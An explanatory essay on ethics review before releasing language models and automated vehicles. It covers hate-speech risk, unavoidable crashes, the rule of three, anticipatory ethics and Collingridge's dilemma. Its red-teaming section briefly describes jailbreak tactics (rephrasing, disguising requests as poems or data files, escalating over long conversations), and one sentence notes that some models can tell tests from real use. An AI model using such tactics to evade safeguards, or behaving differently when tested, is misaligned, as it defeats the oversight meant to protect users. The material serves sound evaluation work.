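# Ethics review of language models and automated vehicles before release: hate speech and unavoidable accidents

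## Language models, automated vehicles and the purpose of review before release

An ethics review is an organised attempt, before a new system is released, to find and judge the harms it may cause. Companies, government commissions, university researchers and regulators carry out such reviews. They try to decide which outcomes are unacceptable and change the design or the terms of release accordingly.

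Much of this work concerns language models and automated vehicles. A language model is a program that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to requests. The chatbots ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. In an automated vehicle, software performs the whole driving task, at least on some roads and in some conditions. Both technologies meet situations that their designers did not specify in advance, and a fault in a design is repeated in every copy. Some mistakes are also hard to undo. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, points out that nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download. A manufacturer can recall a faulty car, but the recall does not help people the fault has already hurt.

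### How a language model produces text

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, take the opening "So long and thanks for" and cut the vocabulary down to four words to keep the sums small. The network gives each word a raw score: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". To turn scores into probabilities, the software raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

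P(all) = e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^0.9 + e^0.1 + e^−0.5) ≈ 3.32 / 7.49 ≈ 0.44

"The" has a probability of 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text until the reply is complete.

Developers can make the draw more predictable by first dividing the scores by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. At ordinary settings, the same request can still produce different replies, including unlikely ones, so a reviewer learns little from asking a question once and getting a harmless answer.

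The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, most of it from the web. At each position, the training software compares the model's prediction with the actual next word and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word. If the next word is "all" and the model gave it a probability of 0.44, the penalty is 0.82; at a probability of 0.08, it would be 2.53. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the average penalty. This procedure does not distinguish decent text from vile text. In a milder example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model trained on many sentences like "The professor said that he" may come to associate professors with men.

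A model fresh from pretraining continues text rather than answering questions. *How language models are trained* (2026), a University of New Mexico teaching page, shows real output from Ministral, a small model by the company Mistral, at this stage. When asked to list three causes of World War I, the model produced what looked like a page from a homework-help site, with user names and timestamps but no causes.

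Two further stages turn such a model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, the developer trains it on sample requests paired with good responses. In preference alignment, people usually compare two possible replies, and training pushes the model towards the one they accept. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a user asks how to embezzle money. The accepted reply calls embezzlement a felony and declines to help, while the rejected one starts by suggesting fake expense reports. This training makes bad replies rarer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

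One of the parts around the model is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before any user's message. It can change the model's behaviour a good deal. Anthropic (2026) tested its Claude Sonnet 5.5 model on 1,350 pairs of political requests and measured how often the replies acknowledged other points of view. They did so 41.4% of the time with no system prompt, and 60.2% of the time on Anthropic's own website, where the system prompt asks for even-handedness.

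Filters are separate programs that block harmful requests or replies. Developers also filter the training text. Jurafsky and Martin report that toxicity filters wrongly flag harmless text by speakers of African American English, and that models trained on filtered text are somewhat less toxic but also worse at recognising toxicity. The version of a model that a reviewer tests may have different prompts and filters from the version the public uses, so a test result means little unless the reviewer states which version it describes.

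Hate speech, the first of the two cases, is roughly expression that attacks or degrades people because of a characteristic such as religion, ethnicity or sexuality, though legal definitions differ. The web contains plenty of it, so a model trained on the web can reproduce it, even for users who aren't seeking it. Jurafsky and Martin cite a 2020 finding by Gehman and colleagues that completely non-toxic prompts could lead models to produce hate speech. Other users try to elicit it. Microsoft took Tay, a chatbot of an earlier kind, offline 16 hours after its launch in 2016, by which time it was posting racial slurs that users had apparently set out to teach it. A developer could prevent most such output by making the model refuse everything near the subject, but then it would be useless to a historian who wants a piece of propaganda explained or a moderator sorting abusive comments, which reviewers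 must also count as a failure.

### How an automated vehicle drives

An automated vehicle repeats the same cycle many times a second. Sensors such as cameras and radar record the surroundings. The software identifies objects in the signals (a parked van, a cyclist, a kerb) and works out the vehicle's own position on a map. It then predicts where each moving object will probably go in the next few seconds, plans a path that avoids them, and turns that path into commands for the steering, brakes and motor. If the cyclist drifts towards the middle of the lane, the software rates a left turn as more likely in the next cycle and plans to slow down early. Errors can occur at every step. For example, the sensors may miss the cyclist behind the van, or the software may detect her but predict the wrong turn.

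*Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a report by the German commission of that name, concentrated on the two highest levels of automation in the car industry's classification. At level 4 the driver can hand over the complete driving task, but only for specified road types, speed ranges and environmental conditions. At level 5 the vehicle drives itself on all roads, at all speeds and in all environments. The limits at level 4 are useful to a reviewer. If the software copes badly with snow, for example, the manufacturer can rule out driving in snow instead of having to solve the problem before release.

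The second case is the unavoidable accident, in which every action still open to the vehicle leads to a collision. If the vehicle's choice determines who is harmed, it is also a dilemma situation. The commission's example is a car on a hillside road that detects several children playing ahead. Driving over the cliff would kill the person in the car, and driving on would endanger the children. A human driver would act in an instant and perhaps explain it to a court later, but the programmers of an automated vehicle decide long beforehand, or set up the training that determines what it does. The commission found this troubling even when the programmers' answer is right, because someone else has then decided whether the person in the car lives. It also admitted that the technology of 2017 could not reliably assess the consequences of a crash in the way such examples assume. Some of its twenty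 rules cover crashes of this kind, including a ban on choosing victims by age or gender.

### Who carries out the reviews

Developers can see the most because they have the model or the vehicle and can change it. Developers of language models usually report their review in a system card, which describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, covers seven areas, from cybersecurity to the handling of harmful requests. It reports some unflattering results, including that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, although safety instructions in the system prompt improved the results. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and used outside evaluators for others. This arrangement is weak because the company judging the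 product also wants to sell it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists both the incentive to keep important information private and the pressure to put speed before caution.

Expert commissions are further removed from decisions about individual products. Germany's transport minister appointed the commission on automated driving, which first met in September 2016 under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge. Its fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop, the head of the German consumer organisations, and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. They heard outside experts, went on test drives and reported in June 2017. Such a commission can set out principles that people with opposing views will agree to. It did not approve or reject any particular vehicle, and two of its members worked for companies with a commercial interest in the subject.

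Independent researchers often find what developers missed or did not publish, as Gehman and colleagues did when they showed that harmless prompts can lead language models to produce toxic text. But these researchers depend on access, and many developers disclose little about how they train and test their most advanced models.

Regulators, unlike the others, can refuse permission. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving wanted vehicles to be officially licensed and then monitored on the road. Language models face lighter demands, since managing their risks remains largely voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make parts of the practice law. Anthropic lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the regimes its procedures must satisfy.

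### The questions a review asks

Peter Dabrock, a theologian and ethicist at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, has dealt with both technologies. In January 2017, as chairman of the German National Ethics Council, he advised the commission on automated driving as an outside expert. Later he wrote an essay on ChatGPT that sets out what an ethical assessment of a language model should ask:

- Does the system cause unacceptable harm, and to everyone or to certain groups?
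- Is the harm permanent, irreversible or very deep, or is it mild? Is it material or a matter of ideas?
- Is the system a problem more or less regardless of how people use it?
- Or do dangerous consequences arise only in certain uses, such as an automatic medical diagnosis?

The answers differ for language models and automated vehicles. A death on the road is irreversible. One hateful sentence from a language model usually does less harm, though the harm grows if the model produces it for thousands of readers, and it falls mainly on the groups under attack. How the model is used matters a great deal, since the same sentence may be legitimate in a moderator's test set and intolerable in a homework tutor. The purpose of a vehicle's trip hardly matters, but the location does, because a slow shuttle on a closed site poses a different problem from the same software on a motorway.

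Dabrock argues that developers should reduce biases as far as they can but cannot eliminate them, because biases also express attitudes. In his view, a review should test whether those attitudes are compatible with human dignity and human rights. Reviewers can also err by blocking a system. Dabrock opposes banning language models because people are responsible for what they fail to do as well as for what they do. The German commission similarly wrote that introducing automated driving may be ethically required if it prevents harm.

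"Harm" in these questions can refer to a hazard, a risk or a dilemma, which call for different remedies. A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as ice on a bridge or racist phrases in a model's training text. A risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, such as how often cars skid on that bridge and how badly people get hurt. A road authority can compare that risk with others and reduce it by salting the road. A dilemma is a choice in which every option wrongs someone, and better statistics will not remove it.

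A language model can nearly always decline to write something. The refusal may be useless or even insulting, but it seldom wrongs anyone as gravely as hate speech does. A vehicle moving at 50 kilometres an hour has no equivalent option, since braking, swerving and carrying on all have consequences for somebody. Reviewers of language models therefore deal mostly with risks, plus some hard questions about where to draw lines, while reviewers of vehicles must also consider real dilemmas, however rare. Engineers can lower the risk of a vehicle facing such a dilemma, and the commission put this first, asking for vehicles that drive defensively enough that critical situations do not arise.

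### The rule of three

A risk is hard to estimate when the harm never occurs in testing. Suppose a surgical team has performed 300 keyhole operations without injuring a major blood vessel. The observed injury rate is zero, but the team would be rash to tell the next patient that the risk is zero.

Statisticians have a simple way to say how large the risk could still be. Call the chance of an injury in one operation p. The chance of no injury in one operation is 1 − p, and the chance of no injury in n independent operations is (1 − p)^n. Now look for the largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean run:

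(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, or 1% for the 300 operations. At the usual 95% confidence level, the clean record therefore rules out an injury rate above about one in a hundred, but not a rate of one in two hundred.

Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, introduced surgeons to this rule of three, crediting the statistician Hanley's 1983 description. The approximation works well above about 30 trials, and even at 20 it gives 15%, compared with the exact figure of 14%. Eypasch applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a vascular injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Yet the upper bounds on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in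 100, depending on the number of patients in each series, and a surgeon could hardly call a procedure safe if the risk might be as high as 12 in 100. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators ask for the same calculation when a feared side effect has not appeared in trials.

The bound is a worst case, not a forecast. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object that the rule ignores what investigators already know, and that a deliberately cautious figure can backfire when used in a later decision. They would start from an explicit estimate based on all the available information and update it with the test results. That is sound advice for an operation with a long history, but a new kind of system has less history to draw on, so two honest reviewers may start from very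 different estimates.

Independence is harder to achieve in practice. A thousand test questions written from one template, or a thousand dry laps of one track, are closer to one test than to a thousand. The tests must also resemble conditions after release, which is hard to arrange for language models because some can now distinguish a test from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

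Even when every assumption holds, the rule limits only the failure rate, and the number of people harmed also depends on how often the system runs. If 10,000 test replies contain no failures, the rule still allows a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that sends a million replies a day would send 300 bad ones.

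## Foreseeable harm and the limits of foresight

The rule of three helps only with a failure that the testers have thought to count. If nobody asks whether a shuttle can cope with children running out from behind a bus, a clean test record doesn't show whether it can. Somebody first has to list the possible harms, usually before any of them has happened. Philosophers call the systematic version of this work anticipatory ethics, the study of a technology's ethical problems before they occur, with the aim of changing the design.

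Much of the early debate was about nanotechnology in the 2000s, when a US research law called for a study of its ethical and social issues. Johnson (2007), in *Ethics and technology 'in the making'*, emphasised that ethics can still influence an unfinished technology because its course is open.

### What counts as foreseeable

A harm is foreseeable if a competent reviewer could identify it from the knowledge available, at the time of the review, about the system and the setting it will enter. A careless reviewer cannot excuse an omission by saying that she didn't think of the harm. However, nobody may fault a review from 2020 for missing a fact that researchers discovered in 2024. The reviewer also need not foresee every detail. For example, she can know that some users will try to make a chatbot produce abuse without knowing how they will do it.

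Reviewers can fail to foresee a foreseeable harm. Suppose a town tests a driverless shuttle in July on a route past a primary school. In September the children come back and cross between parked buses, where the sensors cannot detect them. The danger was foreseeable because the term dates were public, but the reviewers may not have thought of it.

How many harms people foresee depends partly on how they go about it. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compared a control group with one group that worked with stories and another that also discussed them interactively. The researchers sorted the harms that participants named into 17 categories. In the control group, 79% of the answers fell into just three: damage to health, loss of a service or benefit, and breaches of privacy. To measure the spread of answers, the researchers used Shannon entropy:

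H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in category i. H is zero if everyone names the same kind of harm and about 4.09 if the answers are spread evenly over all 17 categories. It was 2.33 in the control group, 2.93 with stories and 3.70 with stories and discussion. Raising 2 to those powers gives the equivalent number of evenly used categories, which is about 5, 8 and 13. Only the discussion group mentioned political harms or violence aided by technology. Entropy measures only variety, and a varied list can include harms that the system could not cause.

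A foreseeable harm is not necessarily likely. The German commission's case of the car on the hillside road is foreseeable but very rare. A harm can also be close to certain and still unforeseeable. Smog was bound to form once millions of people drove in sunny cities, but chemists did not work out how exhaust gases produce it until around 1950.

"Imaginable" is the loosest of these terms. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) separates physical possibility, which is everything the laws of nature allow, from technical possibility, which is what people can build. People can imagine things that are possible in neither sense. A novelist can imagine a car that comes to resent its owner, but to call the resulting harm foreseeable, a reviewer has to point to something in the software that would produce it.

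### The case for looking early

The argument for anticipatory ethics rests on three claims: a new technology can do serious harm before anyone has developed a remedy, developers can still change the design before release, and reviewers can foresee at least some of the harms. If the harm reviewers could prevent is serious enough to justify the search, they should look for it early. Public institutions usually act later. Andrews observes in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that courts mostly remedy obvious wrongs after the event, and that legislators often want evidence of harm before they act.

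The philosopher Seth Lazar considers the argument especially strong under four conditions. According to Lazar (2025), in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they are:

1. Technical progress is rapid.
2. The gap between a research discovery and its use across society could be short.
3. The possible outcomes range from very good to very bad.
4. There are ways to influence those outcomes beforehand.

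Lazar admits that the second condition is contentious, because inventions often take years to become products. But a company can add a new language model to software people already use by sending out an update. Google's founders took about five years to bring their doctoral research on ranking web pages to hundreds of millions of users. By 2010, research on predicting which links people click could reach 700 million Facebook users within months of its presentation at a conference. Automated vehicles fit this condition less well because manufacturers have to build each car, but new driving software can reach an entire existing fleet overnight.

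The fourth condition distinguishes AI from some older subjects of ethical debate. An ethicist can advise a government on whether to permit human cloning but can hardly adjust the procedure. In contrast, a developer can train a language model to respond differently, and a manufacturer can program a vehicle to stay farther from cyclists.

Some critics object to the first condition because they think an ethicist who starts from rapid progress lends credibility to the companies' advertising. Lazar replies that the progress has been real, and that saying what would follow if a system acquired some ability cannot plausibly add to the hype. He dismisses the concern about hype too quickly, because readers tend to forget that such statements are hypothetical.

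### Nordmann's objection

In 2007 Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science in Darmstadt, criticised ethicists on both sides of the debates about immortality, mind-reading machines and other feats expected of nanotechnology for forgetting that these were only possibilities. In what he calls the "if-and-then", a sentence opens with a development that is merely possible and ends with a consequence that demands attention now, by which point the improbable is treated as inevitable. For example, it is reasonable to say that if medicine could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Enthusiasts shorten this to the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is an accomplice to murder.

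One of his examples comes from a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. Patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute in 2006. The workshop's draft minutes suggested that at a similar rate of progress the devices might match natural speech by 2020. But two measurements are consistent with many patterns of growth. If the speed rose by the same amount every year, patients would reach about 22 letters a minute in 2020. If it multiplied by twenty every four years, they would overtake speech by 2014.

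Nordmann contrasts this with global warming, where the public and politicians first became convinced that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it. He wants ethicists to examine what current research promises and whether those promises are credible. A reviewer can adopt much of this approach by asking for evidence of the "if" before discussing the "then".

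Nordmann's judgement of what was credible has held up less well. His last example was a 2006 passage in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people should consider the possibility of human-level artificial intelligence within 50 years, because nobody could rule it out. Nordmann was right that a lack of disproof is not evidence, but he also called the prospect incredible. By 2025, Lazar could describe general-purpose models that produce almost any content a talented human could. An ethicist who followed Nordmann's advice in 2007 would have left the subject alone. How much would have been lost is less clear, since Lazar concedes that early speculation may prove largely redundant once better evidence arrives.

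### Hazards instead of forecasts

Lazar tries to limit speculation with a "technological horizon". It contains the possible worlds that we can understand reasonably well, given what we know about present AI systems and the society that will use them. A reviewer who stays within the horizon considers plausible extensions of existing systems and holds institutions, laws and markets roughly fixed. If she invents both the machine and the society around it, there are too many possibilities to say anything useful about any of them. People can disagree about where the horizon lies. Lazar suspects that even AI capable of transforming every sector of society falls inside it, because such AI will probably resemble present systems and come from the same companies.

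Within these limits, the reviewer looks for hazards and opportunities rather than trying to predict how everything will turn out. A hazard, as Lazar uses the idea, is a feature that makes a bad outcome more likely in a given setting without making it inevitable. Lazar offers this approach in answer to the objection that anticipatory ethics assumes technology determines its own effects. He accepts that anticipatory ethics has often assumed this. Early writers about the internet expected it to trap people in echo chambers, and some commentators on language models expected synthetic text and images to destroy democratic institutions on their own. These predictions were too simple, because laws, habits and business interests also shape what a technology does.

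A reviewer applying the method to a language model might note that the model repeats slurs when asked for historical dialogue, and that a school plans to let pupils use it unsupervised. She could act on either fact. She would not try to predict the model's effect on relations between ethnic groups over ten years. She might also list opportunities, such as letting pupils interview an invented witness to the events they are studying. Lazar thinks academics neglect such opportunities because they are trained to criticize.

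The most obvious objection is that predictions can be wrong. Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, distinguishes two ways of dealing with this. In the generic approach, ethicists consider only features that nearly every application of a technology will share. For example, the developers of nuclear power knew early on that any reactor would leave radioactive waste. In the forecasting approach, ethicists predict particular devices and uses and assess those. Brey prefers forecasting because it uncovers many more issues, although any of the forecasts may be wrong.

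Hate speech and unavoidable accidents are largely generic problems. A model trained on the web learns from the abuse there, whatever product the developer builds. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop, however good its software. Reviewers could therefore identify both problems without forecasting. They need forecasts for questions about use, such as who will try to misuse a chatbot or how pedestrians will behave once they learn that driverless cars always give way.

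### Present harms and scarce attention

Nordmann also argues that ethical concern is a scarce resource and that speculation wastes it. While people worried about machines that might one day read thoughts, surgeons were already implanting electrodes that altered patients' movements and moods. Critics of the debate about AI and human extinction make a similar complaint. Lazar rejects it because concern for one issue may help or harm another, and only evidence can settle which. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, asks why people should not care about both short-term and long-term risks, and the connections between them.

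The evidence so far mostly favours Lazar. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people who read about existential risks became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. The review adds that this finding does not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025) examined each premise of the distraction argument and judged the argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate problems had held steady or grown.

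Review teams still have limited time. If five testers have three weeks before a launch, each day they spend on a remote scenario leaves one less for testing for abusive replies in Turkish. Nordmann's point holds under such limits, and the team has to rank harms by how credible and how serious they are. But a remote harm can rank first if it is grave enough and only a change before release would prevent it.

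### Collingridge's dilemma

Even a harm that reviewers foresee may be hard to prevent. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that to avoid a harmful effect, people must know that a technology has or will have that effect, and they must be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes part of the difficulty to groups that form around a technology and acquire an interest in its continuation.

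Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the effects on social life. Parliamentary debates show that people at the time did know of some harms. In Hansard (1906), a member passes on complaints from Cheshire farmers about the dust that cars raised. In Hansard (1908), Harold Cox asks the government to consider banning from public roads any vehicle able to exceed 15 miles an hour on the level, because fast cars stirred up dust and broke up the road surface. Such a limit on car design was still easy to impose and would have saved many lives over the following century, but Cox proposed it because of harms that a few cars already caused. The effects Collingridge had in mind came with millions of cars.

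Collingridge advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and undo its effects, both at little expense. A language model that runs on its developer's own computers meets this standard fairly well, because the developer can withdraw it within the hour. A model that the developer has published for download meets it badly. An automated vehicle meets only part of the standard, since its manufacturer may correct the software in a day but cannot undo a death. This is a reason to start with a few vehicles on easy roads, where the manufacturer can discover mistakes before they multiply.

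The ability to correct mistakes costs money, however, and Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. If prediction were as hopeless as Collingridge claimed, his own advice would be useless. In 1908, for instance, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. Croy answers that ignorance comes in degrees. The consequences of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the first cars, because people had decades of experience with traffic. Reviewers of the tenth version of a language model can similarly rely on experience with earlier versions, unless the new version can do something that those could not.

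This objection weakens the dilemma for reviews just before release. By then there is a working system to test, and the public does not yet depend on it. Ethicists had much less to examine in nanotechnology in 2007. Yet some choices are already expensive to reverse by then, including the text a developer used to train a model and the sensors a manufacturer built into a car. A review that begins a month before launch may come too late to change them.

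### Averted harms and false alarms

If reviewers foresee a harm and developers prevent it, some of the evidence that the warning was needed never appears, and people conclude that the reviewers exaggerated. This is often called the prevention paradox, though epidemiologists also use that name for measures that benefit a population greatly while doing little for each person.

Lazar gives the example of machine learning in decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Researchers warned that careless use would discriminate against disadvantaged minorities. The harm so far has been smaller than a reader of that literature might have feared. Lazar argues that the warnings reduced the harm, because the researchers exposed the biases, proposed remedies and argued against using the worst systems.

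That may well be true, but the small amount of harm does not establish it. Suppose an observer thinks it equally probable that precautions averted a real danger and that the alarm was false, and in either case she would expect little harm with a probability of 90%. After seeing little harm, she should still consider the two explanations equally probable.

She learns more from a company that ignored the warnings. Suppose harm had an 80% chance of appearing there if the danger was real and a 10% chance if the alarm was false. If harm appears, the probability that the danger was real rises from 50% to 89%. If it does not, the probability falls to 18%. The figures are invented, but they show why the most useful evidence comes from places where nobody took the precaution.

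By this standard, at least one fear looks exaggerated. Some writers warned that targeted advertising would let companies control people's behavior, but research cited by Lazar found that its effects were modest at most, even though companies kept using it widely. For discriminatory software, an investigator would look at firms that bought a system without testing it for bias, or at the same system before and after a correction. She would also need to check whether harm was going unnoticed, because rejected job applicants rarely learn how a program scored them.

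Software makes some of these comparisons easier than they are in public health. A developer can run the versions with and without a safeguard on the same requests and compare the results. If the old version discriminates and the new one does not, the hazard was real, although the test cannot show how many people it would have hurt. Reviewers can help by recording in advance what they expect to happen without the safeguard, how often and by when, which also makes it harder for them to claim credit for every disaster that does not happen. For automated vehicles, the comparison should be done in a simulator or on a closed track, rather than by switching off a safeguard on a public road.

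## How language models are reviewed before release

Reviewers of a language model usually start with a list of possible harms and pick those that matter for the intended use. They test for these harms, add safeguards and test again. Then somebody decides whether to release the model, and the developer publishes a system card. The steps overlap because testers keep finding harms that weren't on the list.

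### Listing the harms

Reviewers need not start from a blank page. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, described 21 risks in six areas. The team worked mainly at the AI company DeepMind. Its areas are:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxicity
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation, such as bad medical advice
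- malicious uses, such as fraud or computer viruses
- harms from conversing with a machine that seems human
- harms from automation, unequal access and environmental costs

The first area contains four risks. A model may repeat stereotypes, or its text may imply that there is only one way of living, for example that every family has a father, a mother and a child. It may also produce toxic language, including hate speech, and it may work worse for some social groups than for others. Weidinger and colleagues say these risks arise because the model accurately reflects human language, so better prediction alone will not remove them.

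Hate speech can come up twice in a review, because the fourth area, malicious uses, covers harm that people intend. A tutoring program that insults a pupil unprompted belongs in the first area, while a propagandist's request for 10,000 abusive posts belongs in the fourth. Cleaner training text may help prevent the unprompted insults. Guarding against the propagandist also requires the developer to limit access to the model and have some way to detect such requests.

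Weidinger and colleagues also marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated", which partly meets Nordmann's demand for evidence of the "if". But they finished in the summer of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They left out models that handle images, risks specific to one application and abilities that then seemed several years away, so a reviewer in 2026 has to add these.

### Choosing the harms that matter

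False statements from a model are serious when people ask it about an election, but usually harmless when they ask it for a short story. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) proposed RiskCards, short, reusable descriptions of single risks, to connect general lists of risks with particular products. Each card describes who may suffer which harm and what has to happen first, and includes a sample of harmful output. Its author must also cite evidence of the harm or describe a realistic scenario. The team published a starter set that anyone may edit.

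Suppose a textbook publisher wants to release a history tutor for fourteen-year-olds, built on another company's language model. The middle column below summarises the published card for hate speech, and the right column adapts it to this hypothetical tutor.

| Field | Published card | History tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Derogatory speech toward or about a group that shares an identity characteristic | The same, including abuse that the tutor writes in the voice of a historical figure |
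| People at risk | Readers (psychological harm), the group under attack (social harm), the publisher of the text (legal harm) | Pupils, classmates who belong to the group, the textbook publisher |
| Conditions for harm | The publisher is at risk only if it does not disavow the text; the other harms lie in the text itself | A pupil reads the reply, or passes a screenshot around the class |
| Sample | A sentence blaming Black people for not trying hard enough | A new antisemitic speech in the style of the 1930s, with no commentary |

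The published card has the code for stereotyping, but the accompanying explanation lists hate speech under demeaning social groups. The sample sentence both stereotypes and demeans a group, so a reviewer searching by category should check both.

The publisher's team next records what it is assessing: the version of the model, the system prompt, the temperature and the screen pupils will use. It then chooses the assessors. Derczynski and colleagues recommend including members of the groups concerned, who can best recognise which stereotypes do harm. They also recommend recording the assessors' backgrounds and giving them some protection against the strain of reading abuse all day.

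Suppose the assessors write 40 requests and run each one 25 times, because the same request can produce different replies. Six of the 1,000 replies are hateful, a rate of 0.6%. All six come from two requests for a speech in the voice of a demagogue, so the rate for those two is 12% (6 in 50), which the overall average would have hidden. The publisher could instruct the tutor to quote real speeches with commentary instead of inventing new ones. The assessors would then repeat the two requests, try new variations, and check that pupils can still get help with an essay on Nazi propaganda. They would also add the requests that produced hateful replies to the card for the next team.

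Derczynski and colleagues want people to review models' replies by hand. Automatic classifiers work best in languages with plenty of data, and they go out of date. Some flagged harmless messages on Mastodon, a social network where "toot" meant a post, because they classified the word as profanity. But reading by hand is slow, and a team that relied on it alone could never read enough replies to detect a failure that occurs once in 100,000. A sensible team would use classifiers to search large samples and have people check the flagged replies and a random share of the rest.

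### Red teaming

In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system misbehave. If a direct request for abusive text fails, a tester may rephrase it, ask for the text as a poem or a data file, or build up to the request over a long conversation. Derczynski and colleagues advise testers to record failed attempts as well as successful ones, because successes alone don't show how hard the model was to break.

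Developers now automate much of this testing. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI used attacking models that adapted their approach to the target's replies. It kept some attackers out of training to check that the target had not merely learned to resist the ones it trained against. In the strictest version of the test, the attacker gets a fixed number of attempts, and the target passes only if it withstands them all.

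That standard is much harder to meet than a good average. A model that resists 99% of independent attacks has only about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of resisting a hundred in a row. Real attackers learn from each refusal, so the true odds may be worse.

Red teaming shows that a failure is possible, but gives little evidence of how often ordinary users will meet it. OpenAI built its main safety benchmark from difficult conversations that its earlier models had handled badly, and warns readers not to take the error rates as typical of everyday use. OpenAI's fixed set of attacks covered biology, violence and cybersecurity, so the high refusal rates on those subjects are weak evidence that the models would refuse to produce racist abuse.

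### Testing the whole system

Most tests leave out the system prompt, filters and search tools that surround a released model. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations from January 2018 to December 2023. Most examined a model's output in isolation, and few studied people using the system or its effects on society. Of the 95 evaluations of toxicity and of how models portray social groups, 23% measured bias by checking which occupations a model associated with men and women, while religion, age and disability got much less attention. The review covers only publications in English and is nearly three years old, so it can't show how much of the gap has closed since.

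*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) argues that testing each component of a system separately is not enough. In its hypothetical example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. One component retrieves his messages about deadlines and late nights, another classifies the case as a crisis, and a third drafts a response to the crisis. His passing complaint ends up as a formal report to his employer, even though each component worked roughly as its makers intended.

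The history tutor could fail similarly. Its search tool might find a propaganda speech that contains no slurs, and the model might add a paragraph explaining which slurs the speaker used elsewhere and why they were vile. A filter that deletes any paragraph containing a slur would then remove the explanation and leave the propaganda, even though the model and the filter might each have passed its own test. Neumann and Singh give examples of such effects but do not measure how common they are. Still, testing the finished product for a few days would be an easy precaution.

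Testing a model without its surrounding safeguards is still useful. OpenAI runs its main safety benchmark this way to make sure that the model's own behaviour is acceptable. If reviewers tested only the full system, an effective filter could hide the model's unacceptable behaviour until somebody found a way around it.

### Safeguards and the decision to release

Developers put safeguards in layers, so that one can catch what another misses. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse forbidden requests, runs classifiers alongside it, and looks for misuse afterwards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, leaving 8.5% for the other safeguards to catch. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

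A developer can also release a model in stages. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, including for white supremacy.

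Critics at the time called the delay a publicity stunt. The lack of misuse can't show whether they were right, but staged release gave outsiders nine months to study smaller versions before the largest one was released and could no longer be recalled. This roughly fits Collingridge's advice to favor decisions that can be corrected.

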